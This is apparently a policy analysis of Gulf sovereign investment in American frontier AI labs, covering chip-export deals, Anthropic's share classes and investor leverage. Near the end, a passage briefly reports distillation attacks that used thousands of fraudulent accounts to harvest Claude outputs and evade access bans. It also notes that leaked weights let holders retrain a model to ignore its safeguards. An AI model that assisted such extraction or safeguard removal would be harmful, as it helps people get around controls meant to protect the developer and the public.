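The best-known attempt to attach security conditions to a private AI deal in the Gulf came in April 2024, when Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. An American company was buying a minority stake in an Emirati one, the reverse of most deals in this dispute. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible use.

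The conditions were a response to G42's history with China. The company had used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, and had invested in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. By then G42 had promised to remove Chinese hardware, and it soon announced that it had sold its Chinese investments.

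Some of those promises were easier to check than others. Microsoft had the access and expertise to inspect the data centres for Huawei equipment. G42 did sell the investments, but the buyer was Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that G42's own chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees. So although G42 had separated itself from China as a company, the people who directed it had not entirely done so. The state-owned telecoms company e& also kept working with Huawei while it owned 40% of Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, though it has since sold that stake to MGX and the American firm Silver Lake.

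The companies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders could not judge the assurances. Microsoft said it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke the terms, which would keep a dispute out of Emirati courts. That is better than an informal promise, but Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 and would lose money if the partnership failed, so it had a reason to overlook minor breaches.

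The deal still supports the case for targeted rules. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers to get American technology, and control of Microsoft did not change. The bargaining worked because Washington could still withhold the most advanced chips. Once G42 had them, officials would have to rely much more on inspections and Microsoft's reports.

### The reply from the other side

An advocate of state control can accept that such rules would work if officials applied them promptly and strictly, but argue that officials never will. Congress ordered the new FOCI disclosures in its defence act for fiscal year 2020, but the Pentagon did not propose a rule until May 2026. In that time frontier labs went from research projects to some of the most valuable companies in the world. CODSIA (2026), a group of defence industry associations, complained that the draft still lacked clear procedures. It also pointed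 out that ownership, voting rights and board seats can change during a contract. A lab that raises money twice in a year could have very different shareholders by the time officials finish a review.

However, delays in rulemaking are an awkward argument for a takeover, because a government that needs more than six years to draft a disclosure rule would probably not take over several huge companies quickly or well.

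Political pressure is a more serious problem. The Biden diffusion rule, which the Carnegie paper treats as a starting point, lasted about four months before the Trump administration abandoned it. Many safeguards also let officials make exceptions. Officials can share top-secret material with a foreign-controlled company if they find that doing so serves the national interest, or leave a commercial contract exempt from the new disclosures. These officials work for the president, who may want a Gulf deal to go ahead, but a state-controlled lab would answer to the same president.

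The hardest objection to answer is that the rules depend on what companies choose to report. Officials start from the Standard Form 328 that the company fills out. The Pentagon expects a bidder to take about ten minutes to confirm that its information is current and complete, according to the Federal Register. That might be enough for a small manufacturer whose owners rarely change, but a frontier lab may have hundreds of investors, some of them funds with investors of their own.

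The allegations about SpaceX show how such a system could fail. Warren and Kim cite court testimony from an investor close to the company's leadership, who said he had repeatedly routed Chinese money through the Caribbean to buy SpaceX shares. The money passed through offshore companies into American funds, so the Chinese investors did not appear in public records. In 2021 SpaceX cancelled a $50 million investment from a Chinese-owned group after the deal became public. The senators acknowledge that nobody outside the company knows how large a stake Chinese investors hold in SpaceX, or whether they gained any influence. Their evidence, drawn from press reports and litigation, does not establish that SpaceX misled the Pentagon.

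Even a company with security clearances may have shareholders whom Congress cannot identify. Conditions on Gulf investors would have limited use if officials could not tell who was behind a fund. An inspector general with the power to demand shareholder records could provide much of that information while leaving the company in private hands, but Congress would first have to create the office.

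## The case that Gulf ties serve American interests

The Trump administration, the Gulf governments and the companies building in the region think Gulf ties strengthen the United States, while advocates of state control and of targeted rules treat them mainly as a risk. If the supporters are right, a lab that builds in Abu Dhabi or sells shares to MGX is helping the country, and the government has little reason to take it over for doing so.

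Supporters of Gulf ties argue first that Gulf money and power speed up construction. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a projection that the world will spend $6.7 trillion on data centres by 2030, and argues that Gulf financing would relieve overburdened American technology companies. Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy in the Biden White House, says he does not know how anyone wins the AI race without partners who have capital and energy and will "reinvest dollar for dollar" in the United States. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes him among its supporters. McGurk now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE.

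The administration also wants as much of the world as possible to run on American technology. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's head of economic affairs, said that winning takes "the best innovation and the most diffusion", according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. He conceded that spreading the technology also creates competitors. Nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, and Soliman expects Gulf data centres with American chips and cloud software to establish American standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa.

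Supporters also say that a partner who depends on American supply will accept American conditions. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador to Washington promised regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. G42 is testing a system that tracks the work done on its chips and would let American officials check who is using them. Helberg welcomed the system but called it voluntary.

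The companies talk less about China and more about customers. Brad Smith of Microsoft said its investment in G42 would help "underserved nations innovate and grow". OpenAI presented Stargate UAE together with matching Emirati investment in its American sites. This pairing is close to the administration's argument.

### How the deals became policy

The Biden administration encouraged Gulf investment in American AI while restricting chip exports. Besides the White House meetings of June 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo personally helped Sam Altman reach powerful people in the Gulf, according to Phenomenal World, and Gulf funding for American AI companies rose fivefold in 2024. But the UAE's ties to China limited its access to American chips, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

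President Trump continued to welcome Gulf investment and promised chips as well. On 15 May 2025, in Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* commits Washington to help launch a one-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. It also commits both governments to make Emirati investment in the United States "more efficient", even though the US government reviews that investment for security risks.

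In return, the UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and to bring its national security regulations closer to America's. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the UAE also agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE could reportedly import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

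The matching promise is the most valuable part of the bargain for the United States. If the UAE completes all five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, it must invest in at least five gigawatts in America. But neither the White House nor the Commerce Department announced a deadline or a penalty, and "invest in" seems broad enough to cover buying a data centre that already exists. For example, MGX and its partners paid $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers and its existing sites. That purchase adds computing power only if the new owners build more than the old ones would have.

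The overall investment figures also warrant caution. The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. By the White House's count, total Emirati direct investment in the United States was $35 billion in 2023. The UAE would have to invest four times that amount every year, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because direct investment excludes small shareholdings. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Saudi visit during the same tour lists a separate $600 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia.

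The governments had promised to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the agreement. At the meeting, American officials called their commitments "ironclad", including continued access to chips as long as the UAE could show that it was meeting the security requirements.

### Pax Silica and the November 2026 pact

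In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to finished models. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 as its eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute.

Joining committed them to very little. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own rules against undue access to, influence over or control of sensitive technology. The declaration sets no chip quotas, requires no inspections and includes no penalty for members that also buy from China. Membership had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by the time of Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean defends the group but acknowledges the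 criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused.

Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) treated it as a regional story because Israel, Qatar and the UAE signed. The other signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Saudi Arabia, where Humain is building its data centres, did not sign.

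The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure they need to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that these include software and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile state a military advantage, a description broad enough to include model weights. The signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on security.

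The declaration does not specify how governments will carry out these commitments or who will pay for them, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out. The State Department announced a $250 million Pax Silica fund in March, but Bureaucracy Times could not determine how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent.

The signatories did not name China, but its state-run press took the declaration as hostile, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused them of building an "exclusive small circle". By signing, Qatar and the UAE accepted some displeasure from Beijing, which is modest evidence that they are leaning towards Washington, although neither document would stop them from turning back towards Beijing.

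### Whether the Gulf could turn to China

Supporters of the deals warn that if the United States refuses to sell, Gulf states will buy from China. The warning has some basis, since Abu Dhabi explored Chinese AI in the first half of Biden's term. How strong the argument is in 2026 depends on what China can offer.

Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, still trailed Nvidia's best products in September 2026, and its next chip, the Ascend 960, was not due on the market until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

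Huawei also has trouble making enough chips. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. No Chinese manufacturer was producing this memory in volume in November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships chips with its own brand of the memory, but nobody has named the factory that makes it.

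Chinese customers also want the chips that Huawei does produce. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and a smaller rival were set to dominate the home market as Nvidia retreated. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but it probably could not spare anything close to the 500,000 advanced chips a year that the UAE reportedly negotiated from the United States. Soliman's warning that China is gaining ground through "sheer chip volume" is hard to reconcile with these shortages, though he also describes the Gulf's route through Beijing as longer and more complex.

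Chinese models are much easier to get than Chinese chips. Phenomenal World reports that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has installed models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek in its Dammam data centres. A Saudi state-backed company also has a $2 billion venture with Lenovo to make servers. Companies can run Chinese models on Nvidia chips, so selling American hardware to the Gulf does not keep Chinese AI out.

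MGX recently increased its investment in a Paris data centre anchored by the French lab Mistral, and Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. Ambassador Al Otaiba says, "We are not hedging," but Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) takes both deals as signs that Gulf investors want options outside the American and Chinese systems.

Huawei's limited output weakens the argument for generous terms. If the Gulf could not get comparable chips elsewhere, Washington could have insisted on stricter conditions, or sold fewer chips, without losing its partners. Supporters can answer that Huawei will improve, and that a country that builds its data centres around American chips and software now will find it expensive to switch later. That is a fair reason to sell early, but less of a reason to give up conditions, because the buyer's alternatives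 are weakest now.

### What Washington gained

Building in the Gulf appears to save little time. Before the Iran war, connecting a 100-megawatt site took an estimated 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to a model of data-centre costs cited by Just Security. Even a six-month delay from the war would more than erase that lead.

The chips arrived slowly too. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for G42 and Humain, enough for one 100-megawatt data centre apiece. By May 2026, a year after the agreement, the UAE had received only a first batch. Gulf investment has so far mattered more than construction in the region, because the labs can spend the money anywhere.

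American officials caused part of the delay, and their caution is the best evidence that conditions on sales can work. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, and it attached security and reporting requirements.

The Commerce Department gave up much of its leverage over the UAE in July 2026, when it let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return, and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company, which would give Washington more oversight of it. The department cited the UAE's support in the war with Iran and its importance as a trading partner, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips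 and other advanced technology* (2026). Those may be good reasons to reward an ally, but they have little to do with keeping AI secure, and Washington can no longer withhold the next licence to enforce the promises the UAE has already made.

The United States has also become more dependent on the Gulf. Altman has reportedly been trying to raise $50 billion or more from Gulf funds since early 2026. A future president who wanted to cut off the UAE's chip supply would have to consider the labs' need for that money, the Emirati stake in American data centres and the customers American companies serve from Abu Dhabi. Just Security predicts that the UAE's influence over American AI policy will grow. The UAE also depends on America for new chips and defence, so neither country could easily end the relationship.

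### Who wanted the deals

Two administrations encouraged the Gulf ties for which critics call the labs disloyal. The government's own agreement included the one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE. Five departments and the White House science office sent officials to the working group in March 2026, and the Speaker of the House told the meeting that Congress valued the partnership highly. A lab that builds in Abu Dhabi under those circumstances is following national policy, so the deal is weak evidence that it put profit ahead of the national interest.

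Better evidence would be a foreign deal that a lab pursued over officials' objections or hid from them. OpenAI's "countries plan" of 2017 comes closer, since no government had asked for it, but the company dropped it.

The deals could still be a mistake, since a president's approval of the site does not make Aschenbrenner's warnings about stolen weights and seized chips any less serious. But if they were a mistake, officials share the blame, and state control would give officials more power over future deals.

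Advocates of state control can reply that officials did not reach this policy independently, and that the labs cannot defend themselves by saying they followed the policy if they helped to write it. Semafor reports that Abu Dhabi lobbied for years for the change of July 2026, which earlier administrations refused because they feared the technology would leak to China. Some officials' families also had business ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers. Phenomenal World argues more broadly that large technology companies gained influence over policy as federal research spending fell, from nearly 2% of the American economy in the mid-1960s to about 0.5% by the mid-2010s, and the government came to rely on them for new technology.

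This reply has some force, but the lobbying that Semafor describes was Abu Dhabi's. Raimondo's help for Altman shows that the government and OpenAI were close, but not who persuaded whom. Officials also held up chip exports for months after Trump had promised them, so they did not simply give way. To blame the labs, an advocate would need evidence that they pressed for the policy themselves, and preferably that they misled officials about the risks. Even that would be a complaint about the labs' influence in Washington, which a lab with no Gulf investors could also have.

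## What foreign shareholders and customers gain from a lab

A foreign state that buys shares in a frontier lab could gain influence over its decisions, knowledge of its technology, or only a profit. Profit alone does the United States little harm, so an advocate of state control has to show that the investor also gains influence or knowledge. The profits so far are large and easy to document. No Gulf fund has announced a board seat at OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, and the contracts that govern what investors may learn are mostly private. Any influence the funds have probably comes less from their shares than from the labs' need for further investment.

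### What the state investors hold

Sovereign funds usually announce that they have joined a funding round without saying how much they paid. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and then joined the $65 billion round in May. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that Qatar's fund also invested in the May round. Singapore's sovereign fund, GIC, was a lead investor in the February round, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Humain's holding is the only one with a published percentage. The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI* put it at about 0.24% of the merged SpaceX-xAI company.

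| Investor | Lab | What it bought | Share of the company | Board seat, observer or information right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led $30bn round (February 2026); joined $65bn round (May 2026); bought more in the November listing; own amounts undisclosed | Undisclosed, probably above 1% | None announced |
| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led $122bn round (2026), its fifth follow-on investment; own amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |
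| MGX | xAI (now SpaceX) | Joined $20bn round (early 2026); own amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |
| Mubadala | Anthropic | About $500m of FTX's shares (2024) | Undisclosed | None announced |
| QIA | Anthropic | Joined $13bn round (September 2025) and $65bn round (May 2026); own amounts undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |
| QIA | xAI (now SpaceX) | Joined a round in December 2024; own amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |
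| Humain | xAI (now SpaceX) | $3bn of the $20bn round (early 2026) | About 0.24% at the merger | None announced |
| PIF | None directly | Backs Humain | Only through Humain | None announced |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI (now SpaceX) | Joined a round in December 2024; own amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |
| GIC | Anthropic | A lead investor in the $30bn round (February 2026); own amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |

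A large investment does not automatically bring a board seat. Spark Capital, an American venture firm, gained representation on Anthropic's board after leading a round of only $450 million in 2023. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*), but their shares carry no vote on general matters. By the time the Gulf funds invested, Anthropic had plenty of other investors to choose from and could offer them less.

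MGX probably owns between 1% and 3% of Anthropic, judging by its profit. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund's unrealised gain on Anthropic was about $20 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading, as Varghese reports. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), valued the whole company at roughly $1.75 trillion at that price. The gain alone equals about 1.1% of Anthropic, so the stake must be larger than that. If MGX had paid the May price for all its shares, it would need about 2.5% of the company to show such a profit. It bought some shares earlier and more cheaply, which points to a smaller stake, but the shares it bought in November point to a larger one.

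Mubadala may own as much of Anthropic as MGX does. Hussain Sajwani, who chairs the private Dubai property developer DAMAC, paid $50 million for some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Mubadala spent about ten times as much on FTX's Anthropic shares that year. If it paid a similar price per share and kept them all, its holding is worth around $30 billion. The two Abu Dhabi holdings could overlap, though, because MGX already owned some Anthropic shares before February 2026 and it is unclear how it acquired them.

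There is less evidence about what information foreign shareholders gain. At a board meeting in October, MGX's directors reviewed several of the fund's investments and noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI and faster growth in SpaceX's business of leasing out computing capacity. Such figures would help an investor decide what to pay for shares but would not help anyone build a model. A state could still use them to judge how badly a lab needs money. Private companies often promise large investors regular financial accounts and meetings with management, and an investor in three rival labs could compare what it hears from each. Soliman's expectation that such stakes will bring insight into new technology is plausible but unconfirmed.

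### How Anthropic came to take Gulf money

Anthropic first refused some Gulf money and later took a great deal of it. In March 2024, after FTX collapsed, its administrators were selling its Anthropic shares to repay customers. FTX had paid $500 million for the stake, which was then about 8% of the company. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers and that its executives cited national security. The report relied on anonymous sources, as The Block noted. Anthropic's founders had the right to reject buyers but were not involved in running the sale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

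The refusal covered Saudi Arabia but not the whole Gulf, since Mubadala and Sajwani both bought shares. Unlike in a funding round, the buyers' money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic got no capital from Abu Dhabi and had no reason to keep Mubadala happy in the hope of more.

In July 2025, *Wired* published a leaked message to staff from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (*Leaked Memo*, 2025). Amodei said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, and acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators. He disliked that, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

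Amodei's main reason was that he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He said that the company had wanted to prevent a race for Gulf money, but that its rivals were already taking it. He saw no inconsistency in favouring a ban on something and then reluctantly doing it once everyone else does.

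Amodei wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf funds, and he proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else. He still objected to large training clusters in the Middle East, because an authoritarian government that hosts them could gain military power or leverage over democracies.

QIA joined Anthropic's $13 billion round two months later. MGX co-led a round in February 2026, and both funds invested again in May. Semafor wrote that the company had ruled out the region's money on moral and security grounds "only to backtrack".

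In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, published in June 2026, Biddle (2026) contrasted Anthropic's investors with a policy paper the company had published the month before. In the paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and warned at length about China's use of it for censorship and repression, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a repressive dictatorship, owns part of the company. He concluded that Anthropic was as "calculating and ethically flexible" as its competitors.

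Amodei answers part of this in his memo. A company can consistently ask for a ban and take the money until the ban takes effect. But that does not explain why Anthropic would leave its own Emirati shareholder out of a paper about authoritarian governments and AI, and Biddle is right on that point. He is accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy, however, and a hypocritical company may still have given Abu Dhabi nothing except shares. To show a threat to security, a critic would need an example of Anthropic changing a product, a policy or a security measure to please an investor.

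Amodei's reasoning also gives grounds for not relying on a lab's principles. He says Anthropic gave way because its rivals had, and any other lab could say the same. But he also says he would have preferred a rule that binds every lab equally. Such a rule would remove that pressure while leaving the labs private, so his change of mind supports a general limit on foreign investment at least as well as it supports a state takeover.

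### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's share structure gives outside investors very little power, whatever their nationality. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before its listing, describes several classes of share:

- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. It elects a majority of the board and has no claim on profits.
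- **Class F** is a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, and also has no claim on profits.
- **Class A** is the ordinary share sold to the public, with one vote each.
- **Class N** gives the same claim on profits as Class A but almost no votes. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold most of it.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the founders. It has no claim on profits and votes only on certain limited matters.

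According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote however many Class A shares exist, so they can fill those three seats by themselves. Even a foreign fund that bought every Class A share would lose a contested general vote by 49.9% to 50.1%.

An investor cannot easily get a seat on the trust either, because the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, and one of the five seats was vacant when the company issued its final prospectus. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Neither arrangement gives an investor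 much influence, though a state that wanted influence might do better to cultivate a trustee or a founder than to buy shares.

The other two labs also deny their investors control, in different ways. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business. At SpaceX, Elon Musk has long held a large majority of the votes. A Gulf fund with a few per cent of either could easily be outvoted.

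Before it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, Anthropic could choose which investors to let into a funding round. Now anyone with access to the exchange can buy its shares, including the Saudi buyers it reportedly turned away in 2024. The company can still refuse to sell new shares privately to a particular fund, but it has no practical way to stop the fund from buying existing shares from someone else. SpaceX is in the same position, and OpenAI would be too if it listed. Government review of foreign investment may catch some purchases, but probably not an ordinary small holding in a listed company.

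Listing also brings some protection. American law generally requires investors to disclose when they acquire more than 5% of a class of voting shares in a listed company. This rule would not cover a fund with 1% or 2%, although large investment managers must also report many of their American shareholdings each quarter. Securities rules bar a listed company from giving important financial news to favoured investors before everyone else. The Gulf funds therefore probably know less about Anthropic, relative to other shareholders, than they did when it was private.

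### What a 1% holder can do

If a Gulf fund owned 1% of all Anthropic's shares, held as Class A, its stake would be worth about $17.5 billion at the first-day closing price.

Amazon and Google's 28% is non-voting, so at most 72% of the shares carry a vote, and the fund's 1% is about 1.4% of Class A. Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, which gives the fund about 0.7%. The fund has no vote on the four directors whom the trust elects, and it cannot decide any of the other three seats if the founders vote together. With ten times as many shares, it would have about 7% of the general vote and still could not decide any seat if the founders voted together.

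Shareholders have some legal rights that do not depend on winning votes. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the fund could ask to inspect certain records, such as board minutes, if it had a proper reason like investigating misconduct, and it could also sue the directors. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit, and a shareholder with at least $2 million of its listed shares can go to court over whether they are doing so. A fund with $17.5 billion could afford excellent lawyers and might cause a good deal of trouble. But a judge would be unlikely to treat model weights or training methods as corporate records that shareholders may inspect.

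The fund could also sell its shares. Selling $17.5 billion of shares quickly would temporarily lower the price, which would annoy employees whose pay includes shares, and the fund would bear much of the loss itself. The sale would not take cash out of the company because, as Zinner notes, trades between investors do not change what Anthropic raised.

The fund's 1% stake does not let it appoint a manager, block a model's release, move a data centre or make Anthropic sell to a particular government. An American golden share would carry more power. An advocate would be wrong to say that Abu Dhabi's votes already give it control over Anthropic that Washington lacks.

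### The threat to stay out of the next round

Amodei warned in his memo that an investor who holds out the prospect of money in future rounds gains "soft power", which could make its other requests harder to refuse.

The pressure would build gradually. When large bills for chips and buildings are coming due, a fund that has invested in every previous round might mention that it would like a data centre in its home country, a special version of the model, or support in Washington for chip exports. The fund does not have to make a threat. The lab knows that if the fund does not invest again, it must find the money elsewhere, and other investors may wonder what the fund has learned. Regulators would have no vote or contract to examine, because the influence comes from informal requests.

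How much the lab has to worry depends on how much it needs the money and how many others would provide it. After its listing, Anthropic is in a strong position on both counts. It had about $131 billion on hand at the time of its October filing, according to Mowshowitz, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and an accompanying private share sale. Together, these sums are more than three times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments that Zinner counts as falling due in the twelve months after September 2026. MGX said in February that it planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, as The Circuit reported, so even its entire annual budget would be less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in November.

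Anthropic's longer-term commitments are much larger, at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing. The company will have to pay most of that from future revenue or new capital. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was still growing quickly. If growth stalled, Anthropic would still be bound by the contracts and would find it much harder to refuse an investor with tens of billions to spare.

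OpenAI is probably more exposed. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The $50 billion or more that Altman has reportedly sought from Gulf funds would cover losses at that rate for about 14 months. MGX has also invested in successive OpenAI rounds, so its absence from the next one is more noticeable.

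American investors have already written conditions into their agreements to fund AI labs. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to provide Anthropic with up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid at once, and can tie the other $30 billion to revenue targets. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic shares as the lab received and used AMD's chips. Neither company needed a vote to set these conditions. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. In November, both companies paid part of the money without waiting for the conditions to be met.

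A Gulf fund could ask for similar terms, with a local data centre as the milestone. The nearest known example is Stargate UAE, which came with matching Emirati investment in America. It shows that one deal can cover both investment and the location of compute, but it is not evidence that a fund pressed an unwilling lab, because the two governments had agreed on the exchange first.

If MGX refused to support Anthropic and the company's value fell, MGX would lose part of its $20 billion gain. But it also owns shares in OpenAI and SpaceX, which might pick up Anthropic's customers. Because MGX has stakes in all three competitors, it would lose less by withdrawing support from any one of them.

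No published evidence shows that a Gulf investor has used this leverage to make a lab act against American interests. That is weak reassurance, because successful pressure would be hard to detect. The lab's own chief executive took the danger seriously enough to warn his staff. For an advocate of state control, this danger is a better argument than the shareholdings themselves, though it applies only to labs that are short of money.

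### Foreign customers

Selling abroad can also make a lab dependent on foreign customers. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), which summarised the company's listing documents. Suddenly losing those sales would hurt the company badly. But that share covers all foreign markets, so one Gulf government could account for only part of it.

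The same documents show that Anthropic depends more heavily on companies at home. Distribution partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47% of its sales. Both companies also own its shares, supply its computing power and sell competing AI. If dependence on a few business partners justified state control, Amazon and Google would be a stronger reason for it than Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI has disclosed much less about its sources of revenue, but it has gone further in courting governments. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (2025), it offered to help foreign states build data centres and to provide versions of ChatGPT suited to their languages and public services. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. A government that accepted would be a customer, a host and a source of capital, which would give it more ways to put pressure on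 OpenAI than a customer alone would have.

Most of OpenAI's government agreements are more limited. Estonia arranged for secondary-school students to start using a version of ChatGPT in 2025. Britain signed a non-binding memorandum that year to explore uses of AI in public services. The Abu Dhabi agreements of November 2026 matter more for this dispute because the emirate also hosts Stargate UAE and owns part of OpenAI through MGX.

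Foreign customers also depend on the lab. A government that builds its schools and offices around an American model needs the lab to keep it running, and the lab needs Washington's permission to do so. A foreign ministry relying on either of the Anthropic models covered by the Commerce Department's June 2026 order would have had little control over its continued access. Supporters of the Gulf deals can reasonably count this dependence as American leverage, although a few more such orders would encourage customers to look for models that Washington cannot switch off.

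### Answers and weights

Customers who buy a model's answers never receive the model itself, so the lab can record what they ask, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. It can also withdraw an old model or correct a fault for everyone at once.

Handing over the weights removes all those controls. The recipient can run the model in private, retrain it to ignore the lab's safeguards, and pass copies to others, and the lab cannot take the weights back. Critics who speak of American companies "selling AI to dictators" often don't say which kind of sale they mean. Only a transfer of weights comes close to the loss that Aschenbrenner feared.

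A lab that sells its model's answers to everyone gives competitors some of the benefit of its research, because they can train their own models on those answers, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The copies are usually weaker than the original, and a competitor must keep collecting answers as the original improves.

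American law has treated selling a model's weights differently from selling its answers. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It left the sale of answers largely unrestricted, and companies never had to comply with it. The order of June 2026 was stricter in one respect, because it stopped foreigners from using the models it covered at all, but it covered only two products of one company.

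Much of the lasting restraint has come from the labs. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. It had already barred customers in China, but Chinese firms kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic reasoned that the Chinese government can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services wherever they operate. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

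This policy is some evidence against the claim that labs always put sales before security. It is also somewhat inconsistent with Anthropic's decision two months earlier to seek money from Gulf states. Anthropic could answer that a majority owner can give a company orders, while a fund with 2% of Anthropic cannot. That is a fair point about voting power, but it does not address the soft power that worried Amodei.

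The rule is also easy to evade. A customer with a 49% Chinese owner passes, and one with a hidden Chinese owner may too. Anthropic has far fewer powers than a government to find out who owns each business. The 24,000 accounts it found had used false information to get around its ban on Chinese users. A government that took over the lab would have to screen the same customers.

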